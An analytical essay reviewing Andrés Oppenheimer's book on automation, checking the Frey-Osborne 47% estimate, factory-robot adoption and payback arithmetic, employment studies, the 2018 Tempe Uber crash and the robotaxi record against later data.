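# Andrés Oppenheimer on factory robots, driverless vehicles and manual jobs

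## The book and the Oxford study behind it

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a syndicated foreign-affairs column for the Miami Herald and hosts *Oppenheimer Presenta* on CNN en Español. He shared the 1987 Pulitzer Prize with the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "every man for himself"), a book about the jobs that robots and artificial intelligence might take over and what would happen to the people who held them. Vintage published Ezra E. Fitz's English translation, *The Robots Are Coming!*, on 30 April 2019.

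The book is about technological unemployment, which is the loss of work to machines rather than to trade, migration or recession. In practice these causes are hard to separate. Oppenheimer (2019), in *The Robots Are Coming!*, writes that Donald Trump won in 2016 partly by blaming immigrants for job losses and low wages that automation had caused. His evidence in the prologue is that the number of undocumented immigrants had fallen since the 2008 financial crisis. That counts against migration as the cause, but it doesn't show that automation was responsible rather than trade or the recession.

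Oppenheimer travelled to Oxford, Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America, interviewed researchers and business people, and drew his own conclusions. He also tried the machines himself. At a hotel on the edge of Tokyo, a robot dinosaur in a concierge's hat checked him in, but a human assistant had to come out from behind the desk when he asked the robot personal questions. He decided that the dinosaurs did nothing a tablet couldn't do, but that other hotels would soon follow, since only two employees were on duty that night for 100 rooms. Much of the book generalizes in this way from one thing he saw to a whole industry.

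The book covers manual workers less than its title suggests. Oppenheimer discusses receptionists, waiters, bank clerks, estate agents, doctors, lawyers, judges and teachers in the opening chapter, but doesn't turn to factory and transport workers until chapter 8. Michael Osborne, an Oxford engineer, gave Oppenheimer a reason for that emphasis. He said machines had long been taking over routine manual work in factories, but could now take over routine office work too.

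### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Oppenheimer's first interviews were with Osborne and the Swedish economist Carl Benedikt Frey. He opens his prologue with their most famous figure, from *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. By August 2019, Google Scholar listed more than 4,100 citations of the paper.

Economists had mostly used a model in which computers replace people at routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules, but have little effect on manual work that changes from minute to minute, such as driving. Frey and Osborne thought that better sensors and very large data sets had made this model outdated. They believed machines could in principle do almost any task outside three engineering bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

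To quantify this, they took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a database for the US Department of Labor that describes what each job involves. These occupations covered about 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks. The appendix shows 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and sewing machine operators, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, clergy and plumbers.

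O\*NET also rates every occupation on scales that correspond to the bottlenecks, and Frey and Osborne used nine of them:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

They then fitted a Gaussian process classifier, a flexible statistical model, to predict the hand labels from these nine ratings. The model gives each occupation a kind of automatability score, *f*, which the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts into a probability. A score of zero gives 50%, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 100%. Occupations with similar profiles get similar probabilities, while one that resembles none of the 70 examples gets a probability closer to 50%.

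Finally, the authors classed occupations that scored above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. The high-risk group held 47% of US employment (about 65 million people), the middle group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. The 47% figure depends on where the authors set the cutoff, and it does not measure the average worker's chance of losing a job.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this for a hundred random splits. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the model scored 0.894. But the test measured agreement with their own labels. They could not check those labels against jobs that machines had taken over, because most of the technology had not yet spread.

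The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the researchers' own labels. The American Action Forum, in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence*, counts this against the study. Surveyors and judicial law clerks, whom the researchers had labelled automatable, received automation probabilities of 38% and 41%, while restaurant servers, whom they had labelled safe, received 94%. Frey and Osborne had presented such corrections as a merit of the method, since the pattern across many jobs could expose a bad label. Osborne told Oppenheimer that the result for waitresses had surprised them, and he took it to mean that they had misjudged the job. It could just as well mean that the nine ratings miss something about waiting tables, and the study provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

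### What "at risk" meant

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do "from a technological capabilities point of view" over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Counted from 2013, that means between 2023 and 2033. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They left out regulation, public resistance and any new jobs the technology might create. They also left out future wages and the price of machines, which matter a good deal for a low-wage assembly plant.

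Still, the paper gave readers some reason to treat its estimate as a forecast. Frey and Osborne described a first wave in which computers would probably replace most transport and logistics workers, along with much office and factory labour, and they suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline. Oppenheimer begins his prologue with the figure they calculated, 47% of US jobs "at risk", but a few paragraphs later he describes the study as "predicting that 47 percent of current jobs will disappear in the near future", which goes beyond their calculation.

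He also gets some individual scores wrong. In his first chapter he lists taxi drivers, couriers and truck drivers among the jobs with a 96% chance of disappearing, but none of them has that score in the appendix.

| Occupation in the appendix | Score | Labelled automatable by hand? | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | 98% | No label | High |
| Couriers and messengers | 94% | Yes | High |
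| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% | Yes | High |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 79% | No label | High |
| Light truck or delivery drivers | 69% | Yes | Medium |
| Bus drivers, transit and intercity | 67% | Yes | Medium |
| Team assemblers | 97% | No label | High |
| Electromechanical equipment assemblers | 97% | No label | High |
| Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers | 95% | Yes | High |
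| Engine and other machine assemblers | 82% | No label | High |
| Aircraft structure and systems assemblers | 79% | No label | High |

Oppenheimer's 96% figure is slightly too high for couriers and much too high for truck drivers. Delivery drivers fall just under the study's high-risk threshold, so they are not part of the 47%. The only transport operators at exactly 96% drive trains. Oppenheimer also puts accountants (94% in the study) and butchers (93%) in his 96% group, which suggests that he grouped occupations loosely rather than holding a special view about drivers. Each score is the model's estimate of the chance that an occupation is technically automatable, but he presents it as the chance that the occupation will disappear within 15 or 20 years.

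Several of these scores also depend heavily on the researchers' prior opinion. They had already labeled taxi drivers, couriers, bus drivers and delivery drivers as automatable in the 70 examples they gave the model. The 79% for heavy trucks is an exception, because long-distance truckers were not among those examples.

The very high figures for assemblers seem at odds with Frey and Osborne's expectation that robots' difficulties with perception and manipulation would remain partly unsolved for the next decade or two. Part of the explanation is that, as they pointed out, a factory can simplify a task until little varies from one repetition to the next. The model may also be part of the explanation. The average rating for manual dexterity was 36 in the high-risk group, 34 in the middle group and 22 in the low-risk group, so needing dexterity did not obviously protect a job. The average rating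 for originality, by contrast, was 32 in the high-risk group and 51 in the low-risk group. An assembler's work requires little originality or persuasion, and that was probably enough to raise the figures.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The main objection to the 47% estimate is that an occupation consists of many tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that about 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. They used survey data on what individual workers do, whereas Frey and Osborne had given everyone with the same job title the same profile.

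Frey and Osborne had already conceded part of this. They wrote that their probabilities apply to whole occupations and do not capture cases where a computer takes over a few tasks and frees the worker for others. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar objection with Oppenheimer and called the 47% figure debatable. On paper, an insurance agent collects and processes data, Bostrom told him, but the agents he had talked to spend their time negotiating, persuading clients and playing golf with them.

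How much this helps manual workers depends on the mix of tasks in their jobs. A delivery driver also finds the door and carries the parcel to it, so a self-driving van does only part of the job. A team assembler who repeats a few operations all day has fewer other tasks left if a machine takes those over. The gap between 47% and 9% is therefore a poor guide to any single occupation, and assembly-line workers have little reason to be reassured by the lower figure.

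*The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017), the journal version of the study, covers the same 702 occupations and uses the same type of classifier. In conversation with Oppenheimer, though, Frey was milder than the headlines. He said he was predicting less a world without work than a more polarised one, with a few new jobs in technology and many in personal services, which typically pay worse. Frey and Osborne both reminded him that farming's share of American employment fell from 60% in 1850 to about 2% at the start of this century, and living standards rose.

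### Short-term alarm, long-term optimism

Oppenheimer reaches a similar conclusion. "In the long term, I am a techno-optimist," he said in an interview for Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?* He said that technology had always created more jobs than it had killed and that he expected this to continue. "The problem will be the short term." He thought the harm would be worse in Latin America, especially in Mexico. In the book's first chapter, he concludes that some occupations will vanish, most will change, and the transition will be cruel.

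His grounds for optimism are mostly historical. He cites the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of textile workers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900, after the introduction of the power looms the Luddites had feared, because people bought far more cloth when it became cheaper. His recent example is Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 30,000 to 45,000 in 2016 and expanded its human workforce by half over the same period.

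Oppenheimer contrasts this with the argument of Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who wrote *Rise of the Robots*. Ford argues that earlier machines tended to arrive in one industry at a time, so people who lost their work could move to another. Artificial intelligence can spread through all industries at once, he says, which may leave workers with nowhere to move. The textile example doesn't refute Ford's argument, because it comes from the kind of change that he says is over. Oppenheimer admits that nothing guarantees the same outcome again.

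Oppenheimer is more certain about inequality. He expects an educated elite that keeps adapting, a second group that sells personal services to the elite, and a third that has no work and may live on a universal basic income. He writes that a factory worker who never finished secondary school will struggle to become a data analyst.

Reviewers disagreed about how well Oppenheimer had made his case. Kirkus Reviews praised *The Robots Are Coming!* as "a keen assessment" that presented both sides. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, writing in 2018, called it a "breezy, superficial survey", complained of factual sloppiness, and said that Oppenheimer played down the upheaval that would follow if whole professions such as truck driving disappeared with no obvious replacement. The muddle over the 96% supports the complaint about facts. The charge that he minimises disruption is harder to reconcile with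 the first chapter, in which he predicts that a large group of people will have no work at all.

A review of *The Robots Are Coming!* in the New York Journal of Books made a different criticism. The reviewer thought Oppenheimer was frank about short-term unemployment and unrest, but found little evidence for the optimistic closing chapter, "Eventually, Automation Will Make the World a Better Place". This criticism seems fairer, because Oppenheimer's optimism rests mostly on precedent, which he concedes may not hold. The reviewer also noted that he interviewed few workers, and compared his message for people losing their livelihoods with the old promise of "pie in the sky".

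## Robots in factories: the 2018 reporting and what followed

For the factory half of chapter 8, Oppenheimer went to Tokyo and talked mostly to people who sell or subsidise robots. Executives at Yaskawa, one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, told him that some areas of Japanese car plants had only 20 workers and about 400 robots, or about 20 robots per worker. He also gives a figure for Japan's whole car industry of 1,276 robots per 10,000 workers, or about one for every eight. The areas Yaskawa described were therefore far more automated than the average for the car industry, which is itself unusually automated.

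Kei Shimizu, a sales manager in Yaskawa's robotics department, said that robots did the welding and painting in these plants, and people kept well away from them for safety. The people mostly assembled engines and cables, which robots weren't so good at. Shimizu expected robots to take over this work within five years, and to start packing bento lunch boxes soon, a job that had always needed human fingers. Oppenheimer thought Shimizu was probably not exaggerating. The consultancy McKinsey had imagined a 2035 factory where a handful of specialists supervise thousands of robots, and Oppenheimer wrote that many factories already looked like that.

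Atsushi Yasuda, robotics director at Japan's Ministry of Economy, told Oppenheimer that the country paid up to 50% of the cost of a robot for large companies and up to 69% for small ones. Yasuda gave the example of a bakery that couldn't find anyone to mix flour and water for the wage it could afford.

Oppenheimer's Chinese examples come from news reports. In 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of the iPhone manufacturer Foxconn, announced that he would buy a million robots within three years to replace his million workers. He fell far short. Oppenheimer himself writes that all of China had 189,000 industrial robots in 2014, when the three years were up. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted 2.7 million worldwide in 2019, after growth of about 85% in five years (*Record 2.7 million robots work in factories around the globe*, 2020). That implies about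 1.5 million in 2014, so Gou's million would have been two-thirds of the world total. The Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported at the end of 2016 that Foxconn had installed about 40,000 of its own robots in China. Oppenheimer mentions the announcement but not the outcome, although the deadline had passed four years before his book came out.

He also describes a phone-parts factory in Dongguan. According to the state newspaper People's Daily, Changying Precision Technology laid off 590 of its 650 workers there, installed 60 robot arms, and planned to cut the remaining staff to 20. The newspaper reported that defects fell from 25% of output to under 5%, monthly output per person rose from 8,000 pieces to 21,000, and productivity rose by 250%. But that increase in output per person is only about 160%, and if 650 people had each made 8,000 pieces and 60 people now made 21,000 each, total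 output would have fallen by three-quarters. Perhaps the output figures cover only part of the plant. Oppenheimer repeats the newspaper's numbers without comment, although it was promoting Made in China 2025, the government's ten-year plan to automate the country's factories.

### The payback arithmetic

Oppenheimer attributes the robot boom to cheaper and more capable machines, rising wages in China, and ageing workforces in Japan and South Korea. His best evidence is the consultancy Bain & Company's estimate of the payback period, the time a robot takes to save as much in labour costs as it cost to buy and install. Bain estimated that this period fell from 5.3 years in 2010 to 1.5 years in 2016 for a company in China.

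The calculation is a simple division:

payback period = cost of buying and installing the robot ÷ yearly saving

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and saves $20,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 1.5 years, as in Bain's 2016 estimate. If halving the wage also halved the saving, the payback period would double to 3 years. In practice it would more than double, because electricity and maintenance cost the same regardless of the wage. If the $20,000 was a $22,000 wage minus $2,000 in running costs, halving the wage would leave a saving of $9,000 and a payback period of 3.3 years. A company that requires payback within two years would buy this robot at the full wage but not at half.

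The drop in Bain's payback period from 5.3 years to 1.5 means that the cost of a robot, relative to what it saved in a year, fell by 72%. Rising wages alone could hardly have caused that in six years. Even if the yearly saving had doubled, the cost of the robot would have had to fall by 43%. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses an estimate for the United States that about two-thirds of that cost goes to specialists who install, program and maintain the robot. On that split, halving the price of the arm in the $30,000 example shortens the payback period only from 18 months to 15.

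Subsidies and shift work affect the payback period more. The same robot would pay for itself in nine months with Japan's 50% subsidy, and in less than six with the 69% subsidy. A robot that replaces one worker on each of three shifts saves three wages, which also cuts the payback period to about six months. These savings were part of the appeal in Dongguan, where the robot arms ran day and night.

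The ageing part of Oppenheimer's explanation also has good support. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other advanced economies had adopted robots faster than the United States largely because their populations were ageing faster.

Oppenheimer expected the same economics to bring factories back from China. His example was Adidas, which planned to make a million pairs of shoes in automated plants in Germany and the United States. In November 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both plants, and it moved some of their technology to suppliers in Asia.

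### The forecasts and the sales figures

Oppenheimer quotes a forecast by ABI Research, a technology consultancy, that annual sales of industrial robots would reach about 900,000 in 2025. He calls this another tripling, but it would have been nearly a fourfold rise from the 245,000 he gives for 2015. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was a record, but a third below the forecast. The IFR expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so installations may not reach ABI's figure until 2030 or later.

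The forecast for China was much more accurate. Hiroshi Fujiwara, executive director of the Japan Robot Association, told Oppenheimer that his organisation expected China to have 726,000 robots in operation by 2019, and the actual number was about 783,000. By 2024 it had reached 2,027,000, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Chinese factories installed another 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of that year's installations worldwide.

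China accounts for nearly all of the recent growth. Subtracting its purchases from the world total leaves about 232,000 robots sold elsewhere in 2019, a weak year, and about 246,000 in 2025. Oppenheimer was right about where the boom would happen, but he presented it as a worldwide invasion, and sales outside China have been close to flat.

Demand within China also spread beyond carmakers, as the federation had told Oppenheimer it would. According to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electronics industry was the largest buyer in 2025, with 96,400 robots, while carmakers bought 78,900. The Japanese manufacturers he met, who were delighted with their Chinese orders, have had to share the market. Foreign companies supplied 71% of China's new robots in 2019 but 45% in 2025. Their sales there still rose from about 100,000 robots to about 159,000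 because the market grew.

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, makes countries of different sizes comparable. Oppenheimer printed the 2015 figures below, and the 2025 figures come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade report on the federation's latest data.

| Country | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
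| South Korea | 531 | 1,066 | +101% |
| Singapore | 398 | 873 | +119% |
| Germany | 301 | 469 | +56% |
| Japan | 305 | 452 | +48% |
| United States | 176 | 323 | +84% |
| China | 49 | 193 | Not comparable |

The world average in 2025 was 152 robots per 10,000 factory workers, or one for every 66 workers. Even South Korea had more than nine workers per robot. McKinsey's factory of 2035 may exist in places, but it is far from typical. Japan had the slowest growth in the table despite its subsidies, and its robot purchases fell by 19% in 2025.

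China's figure is harder to interpret because the number of workers used to calculate it has changed. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third, level with Germany and Japan. After the Chinese statistics office updated its labour data, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas* put the country's 2024 density at only 166, and China now ranks 19th. That is nine places short of one aim of Made in China 2025, which according to Oppenheimer was to make China one of the ten most automated countries, though China had met this goal early under the old worker count.

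### Whether robots cut factory jobs

The layoffs in Dongguan show that robots can replace workers in a particular factory, but not what happens to employment overall. A factory that cuts its costs may sell more and hire more, and its customers have money left to spend on other things. Economists therefore compare whole regions to measure the total effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for the United States between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and estimated each zone's exposure to robots. Roughly, they multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots that industry had added per thousand workers, then summed the results. If carmakers added five robots per thousand workers, a zone with 20% of its jobs in carmaking would score 1 for that industry, while a zone with 2% would score 0.1. Because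 American companies might buy robots for reasons that also affect hiring, such as a dispute with their workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each industry's progress in robotics by its adoption of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. This comes to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that depended on factory workers' spending. After allowing for other parts of the country gaining from cheaper goods, they estimated a national loss of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42% in wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, or around 0.3% of American employment, compared with the 47% that Frey and Osborne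 had classed as at high risk.

The local result is fairly robust. The exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. The result also holds when the car industry is excluded, and the industries that adopted robots were not generally the ones that lost out to Chinese imports. Computers and other machinery had no similar effect on jobs. The national figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how the zones trade with each other.

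The same model helps to explain why some robots do more harm to workers than others. A company saves a proportion π of the cost of a task when it automates it:

π = 1 − (cost with a robot ÷ cost with a worker)

If a robot does for $4 what a worker does for $10, π is 0.6. If the worker costs $5, π is 0.2. The worker loses the task in both cases, but the saving, which raises demand for labour elsewhere, is much smaller in the second. So a robot that is only slightly cheaper than a person is worse for employment than one that is much cheaper, the opposite of what one might expect from Oppenheimer's account of falling robot prices.

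In Germany, by contrast, robots did not reduce total employment, according to *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner. The study covered local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Robots also reduced the number of manufacturing jobs in Germany, but growth in business services made up for the loss. Exposure to robots did not make factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to a different occupation with the same employer, and the decline in manufacturing jobs came entirely from companies hiring fewer young people.

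This fits one of Oppenheimer's predictions quite well. He expected technicians who program, monitor and repair machines to replace manual workers, and some German companies seem to have retrained their existing workers. It also means that layoffs are a poor measure of the harm, because they don't include school-leavers whom factories never hire. Both studies cover periods before most of China's robots went into service, so their estimates may not apply to the machines factories are buying now.

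Heavily robotised countries such as South Korea, Japan and Germany have low unemployment, which people often cite as a reason not to worry about robots. Other countries don't fit this pattern. In 2015 Spain had 150 robots per 10,000 workers and an unemployment rate of about 22%, while Mexico had 33 and a rate of about 4%. Even if robots destroyed some jobs, robots and low unemployment would still go together in ageing countries, because a shortage of workers keeps unemployment low and gives companies a reason to buy robots. Unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work, which is one reason to prefer the measure Acemoglu and Restrepo used, the share of the whole population in work. Low unemployment in these countries is a fair reply to the claim that robots inevitably cause mass unemployment, but it doesn't refute the finding that robots reduce employment in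 the places most exposed to them.

### Assembly and the humanoid at Mercedes-Benz

Shimizu's five years ended around 2022, and people still do much of the final assembly in car plants. Tesla had tried to automate faster with its Model 3, but in April 2018, the year Oppenheimer's book appeared, Elon Musk admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Welding is easier to automate than fitting cables because a welding robot repeats the same movement on a rigid body that arrives in the same position every time. A cable bends differently each time someone picks it up, and the person fitting it works partly by touch.

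Newer robots depend less on everything being in its place. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to the Chinese journalist 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. Tying a bow is closer to fitting a cable than the work of Shimizu's welding robots was.

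The car-plant trial was simpler. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2, made by the American company Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few more weeks of training had improved the robot considerably and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real production line.

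People do this work in car plants today, and the robot did it without a specially built station for each part. But the robot sorted brackets in preparation for assembly and didn't fit them to a car. A 96% success rate also means one failure in 25, which somebody has to catch before the wrong part reaches the line. Google described the trial as a proof of concept and, as 宋 notes, didn't publish the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line. Without those figures and the price of the robot, nobody outside the companies can work out its payback period.

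## Driverless cars and trucks: the forecasts and the record

The first half of chapter 8 is about vehicles. Oppenheimer opens it with Elon Musk's 2015 prediction that in less than 20 years people would keep an ordinary car the way they keep a horse, for sentimental reasons. Oppenheimer writes that he hardly needed to research whether self-driving cars would be on the streets soon, because he had already seen them in Mountain View and Miami.

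Oppenheimer had mostly seen supervised cars, which have a person ready to take over. In May 2017 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took him around Mountain View in a white Lexus. An engineer sat at the wheel, as the law required, and started the car from a laptop. The car kept to about 30 kilometres an hour on nearly empty avenues, stayed behind slower cars, and waited three seconds at every stop sign. Oppenheimer called it the most boring ride of his life. Lauren Barriere, who handled Waymo's public relations, told him the engineers would take this as the highest praise.

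The ride showed that the car was cautious, but not that it could drive without the engineer. Oppenheimer often blurs that distinction. His friend Vivek Wadhwa, a technology academic, told him that Wadhwa's Tesla was already a self-driving car for all practical purposes and that only the law kept Wadhwa behind the wheel. The distinction is crucial for employment because a taxi company that still has to pay someone to supervise each car saves nothing on drivers.

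Oppenheimer garbles the figures for how often Waymo's engineers had to take over. He gives them as percentages of every 1,600 kilometres, 0.5% in 2015 and 0.2% in 2016, on the way to 0.1% or zero, but they should be numbers of takeovers. Waymo's filings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles list 0.8 takeovers per 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) in 2015 and 0.2 in 2016. His second figure is therefore correct without the percent sign, but his first is too low and understates how fast Waymo was improving. The rate fell below 0.1 in 2018.

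The 2016 rate of 0.2 takeovers per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,000 miles, was still a long way from driverless. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At the 2016 rate, those miles would have required about 6,700 takeovers, but the cars had nobody at the wheel to make them.

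### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten at night. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Oppenheimer reports that a few hours later Tempe's police chief called the crash unavoidable, and he takes this to mean that a human driver would have had trouble seeing Herzberg too.

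The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found otherwise. Its preliminary report, published in May 2018, three months before the Spanish edition of the book, showed that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before it hit her. The final report, published in November 2019, revised the figure to 5.6 seconds. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 108 metres in that time, roughly twice the distance an alert driver needs to react and stop.

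The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and relied on the supervisor to brake. According to the Tempe police, the supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

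Oppenheimer compares this one death with the 5,984 pedestrian deaths on American roads in 2017 without accounting for how far each kind of car had travelled. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, or more than 500 million for each pedestrian killed. Uber's test cars had covered perhaps three million miles by the time of the crash, and Waymo's about five million. One death is too few to calculate a reliable rate, but this record was not evidence that self-driving cars were safer.

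Oppenheimer then interviewed Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in Miami. The book's text places the interview months after the crash, but its notes date it to 5 April, 18 days after it. Khosrowshahi called the crash a tragedy and a step back, and said that a mature self-driving car would not have hit Herzberg. He said the technology would be mature in 18 to 24 months, in 2019 or 2020.

### Robotaxis since 2018

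Uber never launched a driverless service of its own, and in December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which now specialises in driverless trucks. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota in 2021. Oppenheimer had watched Ford's experimental cars deliver Domino's pizzas in Miami. Ford planned to make such deliveries routine from 2021, but its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. Khosrowshahi's date was right only for Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, an unusually easy place to drive.

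By 2022 some pioneers of driverless vehicles had lost faith in them. According to El Cronista, Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded the self-driving truck company Otto, said it would be hard to find another industry that had invested so much in research and delivered so little. He expected driverless vehicles to handle nothing more complicated than industrial sites for the foreseeable future. His forecast was too pessimistic. A year later, Schneider (2023) observed in *El éxito de los «robotaxis» amenaza a taxistas* that about one car in ten seemed to have nobody at the wheel in some San Francisco neighbourhoods at night. He still considered robotaxis a marginal part of the city's transport.

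Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as coming next, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, puts the fleet at at least 3,800 cars in September, including more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 200 in Miami.

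Herger's estimate of four million rides a month is probably too high. He starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the state data in Hubbard's analysis show about 1.5 million for all of California in September, a record. California has roughly 55% of Waymo's fleet. If the cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo gives about 2.8 million rides a month, or 640,000 a week.

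In China, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, reported 250,000 driverless rides in a week at the end of October 2025. Waymo averaged about 290,000 a week that year. Latin America is further behind. Waymo currently operates only in US cities, and the foreign cities it named for its next expansion were London and Tokyo. Lower wages also make Latin America less attractive for robotaxis, because replacing a driver there saves less money.

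Oppenheimer quotes a far more ambitious forecast by the consultancy BCG, which predicted that robotaxis would cover a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030. Waymo adds about 50 million miles every three months, or 200 million a year, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is around 0.006%. To reach BCG's figure, Waymo would have to multiply its mileage by eight every year for four years.

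Goldman Sachs made a much smaller forecast in 2025 (cited in Fortune, 2026). It predicted that the United States would have 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, up from 1,500 in 2025, and that they would have 8% of the ride-hailing market. Waymo's fleet is already ahead of that pace. But even 35,000 cars driving as much as Waymo's do now would cover less than 0.1% of the miles driven in the United States.

Oppenheimer also writes that the bank UBS expected private car ownership to fall 70% by 2050, but a summary published by UNAM, Mexico's national university, gives this as a forecast for urban areas only. He took the UBS and BCG figures from The Economist of 3 March 2018. *Selling rides, not cars* (Medina, 2018) summarises another article from the same issue. That article said that the public probably wouldn't be able to buy fully driverless cars for two decades, partly because their laser sensors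 cost more than the car itself, but that robotaxi companies could afford the sensors because their cars would be earning money almost all day. It has proved more accurate about the order of events than most of the forecasts in the chapter.

Oppenheimer reports Google's claim that self-driving cars would cut road deaths by more than 90%. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 per million miles in the previous quarter. The state regulator counts any contact, however minor, so this rate isn't comparable with police figures for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers made a closer comparison over 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

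Deaths are harder to assess. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo has driven more than 300 million autonomous miles. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would have produced three or four deaths over that distance. That is too few to confirm a 90% reduction, although the injury figures suggest that Google was broadly right about the direction.

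### The driver's share of the fare

Oppenheimer argues that companies will replace drivers when they can, because the driver takes about 60% of what a passenger pays for an Uber or Lyft ride. A company without drivers can lower its fares, raise its profits, or both. He adds that driverless cars will cost less to build because they need no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's Cybercab, the subject of Semana's *El robotaxi de Tesla ya es una realidad con Cybercab* (2026), has neither.

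The 60% overstates the saving, because an Uber driver pays for the car, fuel and insurance out of that share, and a robotaxi company has to cover those costs too. If a ride costs $20 and the driver receives $12, of which $5 goes on running the car, removing the driver saves $7, or 35% of the fare. The company still has to pay for sensors, cleaning and remote staff. Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides by Hubbard's calculation.

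Empty driving adds to the cost. In the same quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter:

miles driven per passenger mile = 1 ÷ (1 − share of miles driven empty)

The distance Waymo's cars drove for each mile with a passenger rose from 1.70 miles to 1.92, so costs that depend on distance, such as electricity and tyres, rose by 13% for each of those passenger-carrying miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to open new areas. Human drivers also spend a lot of time driving without passengers, but they mostly pay for it themselves.

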